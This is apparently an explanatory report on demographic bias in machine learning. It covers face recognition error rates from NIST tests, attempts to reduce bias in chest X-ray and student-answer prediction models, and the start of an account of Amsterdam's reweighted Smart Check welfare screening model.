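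The retest also used the same photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru had offered for download, so a company could have adjusted its product to do well on those 1,270 people, or on posed official portraits in general. A new set of faces would have been a stronger test, particularly if it included ordinary snapshots. Buolamwini and Gebru had called their photographs an optimistic sample and expected higher error rates on more difficult ones.

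An auditor who can only send photographs to a product and read its answers can't tell what the company changed. The improvement could have come from more varied training faces, a new architecture or a different threshold for calling a face female. A different threshold alone is unlikely to explain the large falls in overall error, because it would probably have shifted many of the errors from women to men. Either new data or a new architecture could explain them.

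### Face recognition fails in two ways

A gender classifier puts every face into one of two categories it learned in training. A face recognition system can't have a category for each person, because most of the people it is used on weren't in its training data. Instead, a neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. The system then computes how similar two lists are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner.

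A face recognition system produces a *false negative* when it doesn't match two photographs of the same person, and a *false positive* when it matches photographs of two different people. Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

The effects of an error depend on how the system is used. When someone unlocks a phone, the system makes a single comparison, and a false negative usually means they have to try again. When the police search a database for a suspect, a false positive "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates", according to Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In fraud detection, a false positive can lead to a false accusation or even deportation.

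Face recognition systems can rarely use a separate threshold for each group, the simple correction that Cruz and Hardt tested. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system uses one fixed threshold because it usually can't adjust to who is in the photograph. A developer could train a second model to guess the person's group, but that model would make its own errors.

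### What NIST found in 2019

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government files: police mugshots, visa photographs, applications for immigration benefits and pictures taken at border crossings. The mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race.

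False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the high-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

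False negative rates differed much less, often by a factor of less than three, and which groups had higher rates depended on the type of photograph. In the mugshots, white and African American people had the lowest rates. In the poorer-quality border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Police photographers use equipment set up to photograph people of every race well, whereas border officers have little time and less control over the surroundings.

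NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two examples of problems with photographs: poor lighting on dark skin, and a camera that doesn't adjust for very tall or short people. In these cases the best remedy may be a better photograph, which changes the model's input rather than the model. Retraining on the same kind of pictures would fix neither problem. But better cameras won't remove the gap in false positives between demographic groups, which appears even in excellent photographs.

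Grother and colleagues found that some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The gap is therefore not inevitable in face recognition.

### Where the developers work

The best evidence that the faces used in training matter is an exception to the 2019 pattern. Most algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but a number of those developed in China had low rates. All the algorithms were tested on the same photographs in the same way, so the difference must lie in the algorithms.

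Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011). They combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict thresholds that security uses require, the Western combination recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian faces, and the East Asian combination did the reverse. People also tend to recognise faces of their own race better.

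A developer in China probably has more Chinese faces to train on. NIST accepts that too few training images from a group can raise its false positive rate, because the algorithm becomes worse at telling faces in that group apart. But neither study examined the training data. Developers in different countries may also use different methods, or may test their products mainly on local customers.

Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ partly to see whether a Chinese product would show a different pattern in gender classification. It was the only one of the three products that was most accurate on darker men, but it misclassified about as many darker women as IBM's. Their test set covered no Asian countries, so they could not tell whether Face++ had an advantage on East Asian faces.

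The higher false positive rate for women is harder to attribute to a developer's location, because it appeared consistently across algorithms and datasets. Developers everywhere may train on too few women, or women's faces, as they appear in photographs, may be harder for current methods to tell apart. NIST attributes false positives mainly to physical similarity between faces. Training images could still matter, because a network trained on few faces from a group may not learn the small differences between its members' faces.

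### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Face recognition has become much more accurate. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. But he reports that for most of the algorithms submitted to NIST since 2019, the rate of false matches still depends on who is being compared. For one algorithm, among men aged 20 to 35, the rates he highlights range from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550.

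Searching a database multiplies these differences. The *false match rate* is the chance that a single comparison of two different people produces a match. If a search compares a photograph with everyone in the database, then as long as the result is small:

chance of a false alarm ≈ number of people in the database × false match rate

Grother works through a database with two groups. For simplicity, he assumes that people are never mistaken for someone in the other group.

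| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the database | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of a false alarm per search | 20% | 0.8% |
| False alarms in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

Group 1 makes up a fifth of the database and half the searches but gets 96% of the false alarms. Its false match rate is 100 times the other group's, but its chance of a false alarm is only 25 times as high, because Group 1 is smaller and its members have fewer people to be confused with.

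The same effect complicates NIST's current results for database searches. In one example from the 2025 guide, East Asian women were about 200 times as likely as Eastern European women to cause a false alarm. In another, West African women were about 19 times as likely. But NIST's test database held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If the simple formula holds for these algorithms, adjusting for those numbers lowers the first ratio to roughly 60 per comparison and raises the second to roughly 50, so the two groups would be almost equally disadvantaged.

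NIST warns that its figures don't apply to databases with a different mix of people, and that some algorithms don't follow the formula. In one of the guide's examples, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

In his June 2026 presentation, Grother showed results with each algorithm's threshold set to produce a false alarm in about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women. At that setting, one algorithm produced a false alarm in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women. An operator could raise the threshold until that rate was acceptable, but the system would then miss more genuine matches in every group.

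The 2019 and 2025 results come from different tests, so comparing their largest ratios wouldn't reliably show a trend. In both, the gap varies enormously between algorithms. Some developers had nearly eliminated it by 2019, while others were still selling or submitting algorithms with very large gaps years later. Grother advises buyers to check the public test results, avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary between groups, and ask developers to fix the ones that do.

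### When a better algorithm doesn't reach the people affected

An improved algorithm helps only if the organisations that use face recognition install it. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that allow regular upgrades. Organisations also need to measure errors on their own photographs, because NIST tests prototypes that may differ from the product on sale, and pictures from a shop's security camera are very different from those taken in a visa office.

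The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for people on a watchlist. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which NIST quotes in its guide, the system produced thousands of false matches. In December 2023 the commission barred the company from using the technology for five years.

Many police searches instead have no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces, for an officer to examine. A search for someone who isn't in the database therefore always returns false candidates, whatever the person's group. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate are immaterial in this setting, and that the officer's ability to judge the candidates matters instead. They cite evidence that people often do this badly, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex and on those of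 the people in the photographs.

Grother's slides include the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, both arrested after face recognition led the police to the wrong man. A better algorithm might have put the right person higher on the list of possible matches, if he was in the database, but it would not have made the officers more careful.

### Collecting more varied faces

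Many collections of face photographs start with an automatic face detector, which searches a large number of pictures and keeps those with a face in them. MegaFace's million images were chosen this way from 100 million on the photo-sharing site Flickr. If the detector misses darker-skinned faces more often, the collection will contain fewer of them, and a person checking it will never see the missing pictures. IJB-A was collected without face detectors for this reason, but it still contained few darker-skinned women.

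Another approach is to choose people deliberately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. They took photographs from parliamentary websites, which had known individuals, a good balance of men and women, and pictures that were free to copy. But politicians' portraits are evenly lit and show people facing the camera with a neutral expression or a smile, so a model trained only on them might do poorly with other kinds of pictures.

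Permission to copy a photograph also doesn't mean that the person in it has consented. A politician can expect the public to use an official portrait, but someone whose friend posted a holiday picture may have no idea that a company is training software on it. Buolamwini and Gebru write that accountability should include ways for people to give consent and seek redress, although their study doesn't address these. Asking each person would make a collection slower and more expensive to build, and the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

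The photographs then need labels. Race is an awkward label because its meaning varies between countries and people who identify as Black can have many different skin tones. A collection could include many Black people but none with the darkest skin. Skin type is more precise, but the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types is also biased, because three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, which leaves few distinctions for everyone else.

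Estimating skin type from a photograph adds error, because a face looks lighter or darker depending on the lighting and the camera. The standard method uses a questionnaire and an instrument that measures skin colour directly. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced the problem by combining the six types into two groups, I to III and IV to VI, so that an error mattered only if it put a face in the wrong group.

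Face recognition networks also need several training photographs of each person, labelled with that person's identity, to learn what stays the same when the lighting, pose or age changes. A collection with one portrait per politician can be used to test a gender classifier but not to train a face recognition network. Governments have huge numbers of suitable photographs, but they collected them for visas, border control and policing. NIST tests algorithms on its photographs without releasing them to developers.

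It is hard to say how much a developer would gain from this work. The retest of the gender classifiers couldn't show what the companies had changed, and the comparison between Chinese and other algorithms wasn't an experiment. Tan and colleagues' results with hospital records are another reason for caution. A developer with few well-labelled photographs may do better to follow Ceccon and colleagues' advice and keep them for testing, since 1,270 photographs were enough to expose the errors in three commercial products.

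### Searching for a fairer architecture

Developers who train on the same faces can still produce different models, because each developer chooses how many layers the network has, how the layers connect and what each one computes. They also choose the *hyperparameters*, settings that control training, such as how much the weights change at each step. Developers often start from a well-known architecture that did well on accuracy tests, then try to correct any bias by adjusting the data, adding a penalty during training or changing the outputs.

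In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues argue that these corrections have had limited success in face recognition because some of the bias comes from the architecture. They used *neural architecture search*, in which a program trains and measures many designs, using the results to decide what to try next. Their search, which they describe as the first to aim for fairness, varied the architecture and hyperparameters together, looking for models that were both accurate and fair.

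A search with two aims needs a rule for deciding which models are better. Suppose that it has tried four designs:

| Design | Overall error | Gap in error between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 4 points |
| B | 4% | 3 points |
| C | 3% | 5 points |
| D | 6% | 2 points |

Design B beats design A on both measures (it *Pareto-dominates* A), so the search can discard A. None of B, C and D dominates another, because whichever is better on one measure is worse on the other. Someone still has to choose among these three by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

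Dooley and colleagues report that their search produced a set of models that dominated all other high-performing architectures and existing methods for reducing bias, often by large margins. They tested the models on CelebA and VGGFace2, the two most widely used datasets for identifying faces, both made up largely of photographs of well-known people.

This is a stronger result than a narrower gap alone, because a model can't lower its overall error just by becoming less accurate for some groups. It could still have become less accurate for one group while improving for another, so a developer should check each group's error before adopting it.

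By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, a different architecture is most likely to help where more photographs would not. A developer could check whether more photographs would help by adding them in stages and seeing whether the gap keeps shrinking.

The claim that bias is inherent in architectures needs qualification. If one design has a smaller gap than another after training on the same faces, the design matters, but the choice of faces could matter too. Differences in architecture alone would not easily explain why algorithms from China did better on East Asian faces while others did worse on them. More likely, the training data largely determine which groups a network confuses, and the architecture affects how badly it confuses them.

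The search also varied the hyperparameters, so a model's advantage may not come only from its structure. A developer without the resources to search through architectures might get some of the benefit by carefully tuning the training of an existing one and measuring the gap each time. Careful tuning did well in the 2026 benchmark of bias-reduction methods.

Either kind of search needs photographs with reliable group labels, because the program measures the gap for every design it tries. Researchers therefore still have to collect varied faces, although mainly for measurement. The search also takes a lot of computing, since the program has to train many networks, at least partly, to find a few good ones. It can only reduce the gap it measures, so a design that does well on photographs of celebrities may not do well on border pictures, where the system has to keep false matches extremely rare.

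A buyer can't easily tell whether a product's developer chose its architecture for fairness. NIST tests algorithms as black boxes to protect developers' intellectual property, so it can measure the gaps but not identify what produced them. A developer who had searched for a fairer architecture could still submit the resulting algorithm to NIST, which would measure its false match rates on government photographs the developer had never seen.

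## Chest X-ray and student-performance models: changing how the network is trained

Developers who don't have the resources to search for a new architecture can keep the one they have and change how they train it, by reweighting the examples or changing the training objective. Researchers have tried this on networks that detect disease in chest X-rays and on models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly.

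### Which patients the networks miss

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on 707,626 images from three US collections, which came from a Boston hospital, Stanford and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). One label, "no finding", means that the X-ray shows no disease. The researchers focused on ill patients whom the network labelled "no finding", because a hospital that used the network to decide who sees a doctor first would put these patients last.

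In the Boston collection, the network made this mistake more often with women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It also raised fewer false alarms for these groups, so it was biased towards labelling them healthy rather than just less accurate for them. In the NIH collection, the mistake was more common with men and people over 80, though there were few test images of people that old. More recent networks have similar problems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate at which a newer model wrongly cleared ill patients differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

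As in the lender's trial, another metric leads to the opposite conclusion. A "no finding" result was more often correct for women and younger people because fewer of them were ill.

The labels may also be biased, which changing the training method would not fix. A program extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The reports themselves could also reflect doctors' tendency to miss disease in some patients.

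### Race in the pixels

An X-ray has no "race" field to delete. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images in which radiologists can't see it. They measured success by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person in a category than to a randomly chosen person outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals whose images they hadn't been trained on.

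The researchers could not find where the information came from. A model that used only body mass index reached an AUC of 0.55, and one that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. A ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Disease may contribute, since the AUC fell to 0.75 for a network trained on data with equal disease patterns across races.

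How well models can predict race varies across other kinds of medical data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. By contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but race much less accurately. They apparently predicted race only through other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

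Gichoya's team concluded that making X-ray networks "colorblind" might be impossible. But a network that can infer a patient's race doesn't necessarily use it when making a diagnosis.

### Three ways to change the training

*Rebalancing* means reweighting the examples, or showing some of them to the network more often. One common formula for the weights depends on both an example's group and its label:

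weight = share of examples in the group × share with the label ÷ share with both

Suppose 20% of X-rays come from group B and 30% of all X-rays show disease. If group and disease were unrelated, 6% of the X-rays would show a diseased patient from group B. If only 3% do, each of those X-rays gets a weight of 0.06 ÷ 0.03, or 2.

*Worst-group training* replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the network currently serves worst:

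objective = the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose nine in ten X-rays come from group A and the rest from group B, with an average loss of 0.30 for group A and 0.50 for group B. A change to the network would lower group A's loss to 0.28 but raise group B's to 0.55. This change would count as an improvement in ordinary training, because the overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.307, but not in worst-group training, because the highest group loss rises. In practice, the program repeatedly measures each group's loss and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.

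*Adversarial training* adds a second network. The first part of the X-ray network, the encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers called a *representation*, from which the rest of the network predicts disease. The second network, the adversary, tries to predict the patient's group from the same list. Training adjusts the adversary to make its own loss as small as possible. At the same time, it adjusts the X-ray network to minimise a different objective:

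objective = disease loss − λ × adversary's loss

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective is lower when the adversary can't predict group membership from the representations. The weight λ (lambda) controls how much accuracy in detecting disease the training will sacrifice for this. With two equally large groups, an adversary that can only guess has a loss of about 0.69. Suppose one encoder has a disease loss of 0.30 and an adversary's loss of 0.20, and a second has losses of 0.34 and 0.69. When λ is 0.05, the objective is 0.29 for the first encoder and about 0.31 for the second, so training favors the first, which detects disease more accurately. When λ is 1, the objectives are 0.10 and −0.35, so training favors the second, whose representations reveal less about group membership. When λ is 0, the adversary has no effect on the encoder.

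If an illness is more common in one group, any representation that captures the illness also helps predict a patient's group. A variant called *conditional* adversarial training therefore hides group membership only among patients with the same diagnosis.

Adversarial training can also be unstable. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* trained 100 versions of its network because the results were so sensitive to the random starting weights, then kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. Choosing the best of 100 partly rewards luck, so the chosen version needs to be tested on new data.

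### Closing the gap at one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested these remedies on a large scale. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images, covering every combination of:

- four tasks: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, air around the lungs, and "no finding"
- four ways of grouping patients: by age, race, sex, and race and sex together
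- six training methods, including ordinary training, rebalancing, worst-group training and both kinds of adversarial training
- 12 settings for each method, with three repeats

With ordinary training, the rate at which networks missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those 80 or over. Worst-group and adversarial training could close this gap with little change in AUC. Rebalancing also reduced gaps in some cases.

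The researchers also measured how well a simple model could predict the patient's group from each network's representation. Networks whose representations made the group easier to predict tended to have larger gaps between groups. For age and "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. This is consistent with networks using group membership as a shortcut, although a correlation can't prove it.

For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have lower precision and larger differences in calibration between groups. A doctor who treated the score as a probability could therefore overestimate the risk for one group and underestimate it for another.

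### Fairness often didn't carry over

Yang's team then tested the networks on five other collections, two from Maryland and one each from California, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

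A network can become unfair at a new hospital without anyone changing it:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + increase in group 1's error rate − increase in group 2's error rate

For example, one network trained on the Stanford images wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Equalising the error rates at Stanford could not have prevented this gap, because they were already nearly equal.

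A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing any images from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for measurements in Boston that would predict fairness elsewhere, testing them on 42 combinations of new image collection, prediction task and patient grouping. Among networks with adequate accuracy, choosing the one whose representation revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Ordinary (unconditional) adversarial training did best among the training methods.

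The evidence for race is more limited than the number of combinations suggests. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so Stanford was the only new hospital where the researchers could test whether fairness by race carried over from Boston.

### Hiding too much

These results could tempt developers to hide group membership completely. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show mathematically why that can do harm. If representations follow the same pattern in every group, the network must predict disease equally often in every group, whatever the true rates are. It follows that:

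error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between their disease rates

If 20% of group A and 8% of group B are ill, a network that flags the same share of each group will have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 12 percentage points. If it correctly flags the 20% of group A who are ill, it must also flag 20% of group B, including healthy people who make up at least 12% of that group.

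Hiding the group only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem and equalises error rates, but the scores then generally can't be calibrated in both groups. It can also hide real differences in disease severity.

The researchers tested both approaches on Stanford X-rays after removing half of the women's positive cases, so that disease rates differed more between the sexes. They used a method called fair normalizing flows instead of an adversary. In the table, precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and the calibration gap compares the sexes by how far their average predicted risk is from their actual disease rate.

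| Condition and training | AUC | Gap in error rates | Gap in precision | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fluid in the lungs, sex hidden overall | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Fluid in the lungs, sex hidden within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, sex hidden overall | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
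| Enlarged heart, sex hidden within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Both approaches narrowed the gap in error rates and widened the other two. The damage was greater on some tabular datasets. On a Dutch dataset, hiding the group overall cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31.

Even the strongest settings didn't hide sex completely on the X-rays. A separate model could still predict it with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw benefits because their methods left much of the information in place. This would reconcile their results with Yang's. Ordinary training seems to encode more about the group than a diagnosis needs, and removing the excess can help. Parikh and colleagues advise developers to keep only as much group information as accurate and fair predictions require.

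They also prove that hiding the group within each diagnosis keeps working at a new hospital if only the disease rates change. But Yang's team found significant differences between hospitals in both the images and the disease rates.

### Newer tests on X-rays

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, kept a trained network's encoder and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. This took less computation because it meant retraining about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. It reduced bias about as much as, and sometimes more than, retraining the whole network with reweighting, adversarial training or extra altered images of the worse-served groups.

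The best results came from combining the new layer with *active learning*, which selects the images for which the current model's predictions are least certain. Training started with 15,000 labelled images and added 2,000 in each of ten rounds. The gaps between groups shrank on both the Stanford images and the Boston images, which the network had not trained on. This is more encouraging than Yang's results, but it covers only one new hospital. The main measure of bias also depends partly on how common a disease is in each group.

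In one example, the researchers measured how often the model missed fluid around the lungs in women. The rate fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, but rose slightly for Asian women, from 13.6% to 13.9%. The largest gap between the groups fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0. However, the researchers had chosen thresholds meant to catch more than 95% of cases, and the model still missed about 14% to 15% in each group, which matters more than the narrower gap.

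In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) combined balanced sampling with adversarial training in a network that detects pneumonia. For each sex, their test set had 250 people with pneumonia and 250 without.

| | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |
| Pneumonia cases found | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |

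The gap in false alarms shrank from 18 people to 6, mostly because false alarms rose among healthy men. The gap in cases found grew from 5 to 14. The new network also used a lower threshold, which would tend to increase both false alarms and cases found. With so few patients, chance could explain some of these changes.

*Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches on the NIH images, including software that alters an X-ray to disguise the patient's age or sex. It found no significant difference among the six approaches in how much the AUC varied across groups.

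### Deciding what data to collect

Sometimes developers need to change the data before they change how the network is trained. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that searches a dataset for potential shortcuts. In one image collection, the biggest risks were the height and width of the images and the year of collection.

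AEquity, the method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, estimates how hard each group's data are to learn. It starts with a small sample, such as 512 X-rays from Black patients and 512 from white patients. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, trains on increasing numbers of examples. AEquity then plots the reconstruction error against the number of examples and uses the curve's shape to estimate how many examples are needed to learn the group's data. The score is that number expressed as a power of two, so 7 means 128 examples and 8 means 256.

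Developers can use the scores in two ways:

- **To choose a label.** They compare the groups' scores under each possible label and prefer the label with the smallest difference. Among high-risk patients in the hospital cost data, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47 with total cost as the label. With chronic conditions as the label, it was not significantly different from zero.
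- **To choose whom to collect data from.** They also calculate a score for the groups combined. If combining them makes the data no harder to learn, a balanced sample should be enough. If it makes the data harder to learn, the developers should concentrate on the disadvantaged group.

The researchers used this advice to build training sets of 30,000 X-rays, and compared the resulting networks with ones trained on data chosen without it. For nine findings, the relative gap in AUC between Black and white patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%. The table shows five of these findings.

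| Finding | White patients' AUC, before → after | Black patients' AUC, before → after | Reduction in gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29.0% |

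The largest percentage is for a gap that was already tiny. The result for collapsed lung tissue is more useful, because the network got much better for Black patients without getting worse for white patients. For pneumonia, the gap shrank only because the network got worse for white patients, and for consolidation, the network got worse for both groups.

The gains were smaller with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate type of network. For four of the nine findings, the mix of patients AEquity recommended matched the original data, so nothing changed. For pneumonia, Black patients' AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.784, and white patients' AUC did not fall.

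In these experiments, the researchers "collected" data by selecting images from existing archives rather than recruiting patients, so the results don't show what AEquity-guided collection would cost. They also couldn't test whether the X-ray labels were biased, because they had no better labels to compare them with.

### Predicting students' answers

Online learning systems use *knowledge tracing* models, which predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The predictions can determine which skills the student practises and when practice stops. If a model is less accurate for one group of students, they may get the wrong exercises.

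In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues audited four architectures on two datasets. Eedi contains 15.9 million answers to maths questions from 118,971 students, and OULAD contains 166,875 assignments from 19,822 students at the UK's Open University. The researchers tried ordinary training, reweighting by group and label, and adversarial training.

They measured disparity with *ABROCA*, the absolute area between two ROC curves. An ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. With one curve for each group:

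ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

Here x is the false positive rate. An ABROCA of 0 means that the two groups' ROC curves are identical. If the curves cross, the groups can have the same AUC even though the model works differently for them, but ABROCA will still be above 0.

On Eedi, three of the architectures had an ABROCA of 0.018 between students eligible for free school meals or similar support and other students. The fourth, AKT, had an ABROCA of 0.023 but was also the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.807 compared with 0.757 to 0.765 for the others. When the researchers removed the component of AKT that estimates each question's difficulty, its AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, so that component was responsible for both the extra accuracy and the extra disparity.

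### Reweighting and adversarial training had little effect

On OULAD, reweighting changed ABROCA between men and women by at most 0.0014. Retraining the same model from different random starting weights could change it by more. The next table shows ABROCA, then AUC, for adversarial training as the researchers increased λ. DKT, SAKT and DKVMN are the other three architectures.

| Training | AKT | SAKT | DKT | DKVMN |
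| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.019, 0.839 | 0.015, 0.839 | 0.018, 0.840 | 0.018, 0.841 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.1 | 0.018, 0.838 | 0.014, 0.838 | 0.018, 0.839 | 0.018, 0.840 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.3 | 0.017, 0.839 | 0.015, 0.838 | 0.020, 0.839 | 0.018, 0.840 |
| Adversarial, λ = 1 | 0.004, 0.711 | 0.017, 0.837 | 0.018, 0.838 | 0.018, 0.839 |

Only AKT's disparity (ABROCA) fell substantially, and only when its AUC had dropped by 13 points. The fall was not statistically significant, because such an inaccurate model produces erratic curves.

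A faulty adversary probably doesn't explain the remaining disparity, because at λ = 1 the adversary predicted the student's group no better than chance. Dang and colleagues suggest that the disparity comes from noisier or sparser data for some groups. If so, Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that the remedy would be better features or more records, which these methods don't provide.

The measured disparity between men and women also depended on the score at which an OULAD assignment counted as correct. The researchers used a cut-off of 70, at which all four models had a significant disparity before correction for multiple tests and three still did afterwards. At 60, none did. At 40, the official pass mark, the disparity was larger than at 70.

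### From stored data to clinics and classrooms

All these X-ray and student results come from stored data. No one measured whether a retrained network led to earlier treatment for the patients it had been missing, or gave a student more suitable exercises. The tests also leave out the radiologists and teachers who might notice a mistake or ignore a correct prediction.

Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require developers to test clinical AI on data from other hospitals. They recommend that hospitals keep measuring a model's results for each group after installing it. For learning systems, Dang's team suggests returning to an earlier architecture when a system fails an audit, or having people review decisions about the skills and groups affected. Amsterdam tested reweighting in a live pilot of a model that screened welfare applications.

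## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: reweighting the training data

In 2023 Amsterdam used a reweighted model called Smart Check to screen real welfare applications. The model had looked fair in testing, but in the live pilot it was biased against different groups than before the reweighting, and the city stopped using it.

By giving its code and documentation to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city let outsiders study the failure in unusual detail. Lighthouse published its technical analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw also interviewed officials and critics for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

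### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. They find no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

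Officials had reason to worry about bias. A national algorithm for child care benefits had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

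Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

score = S(baseline + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + … + f₁₅(feature 15))

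The function S converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, each extra address would add the same amount to the total, but with a curve, the second address can add more than the fifth. The method can also include terms for pairs of features. Staff can see how much each feature added to an applicant's score, but they can't tell from this whether the feature is a proxy for something else.

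The system flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

### Learning from past investigations

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned mostly from people someone had already found suspicious.
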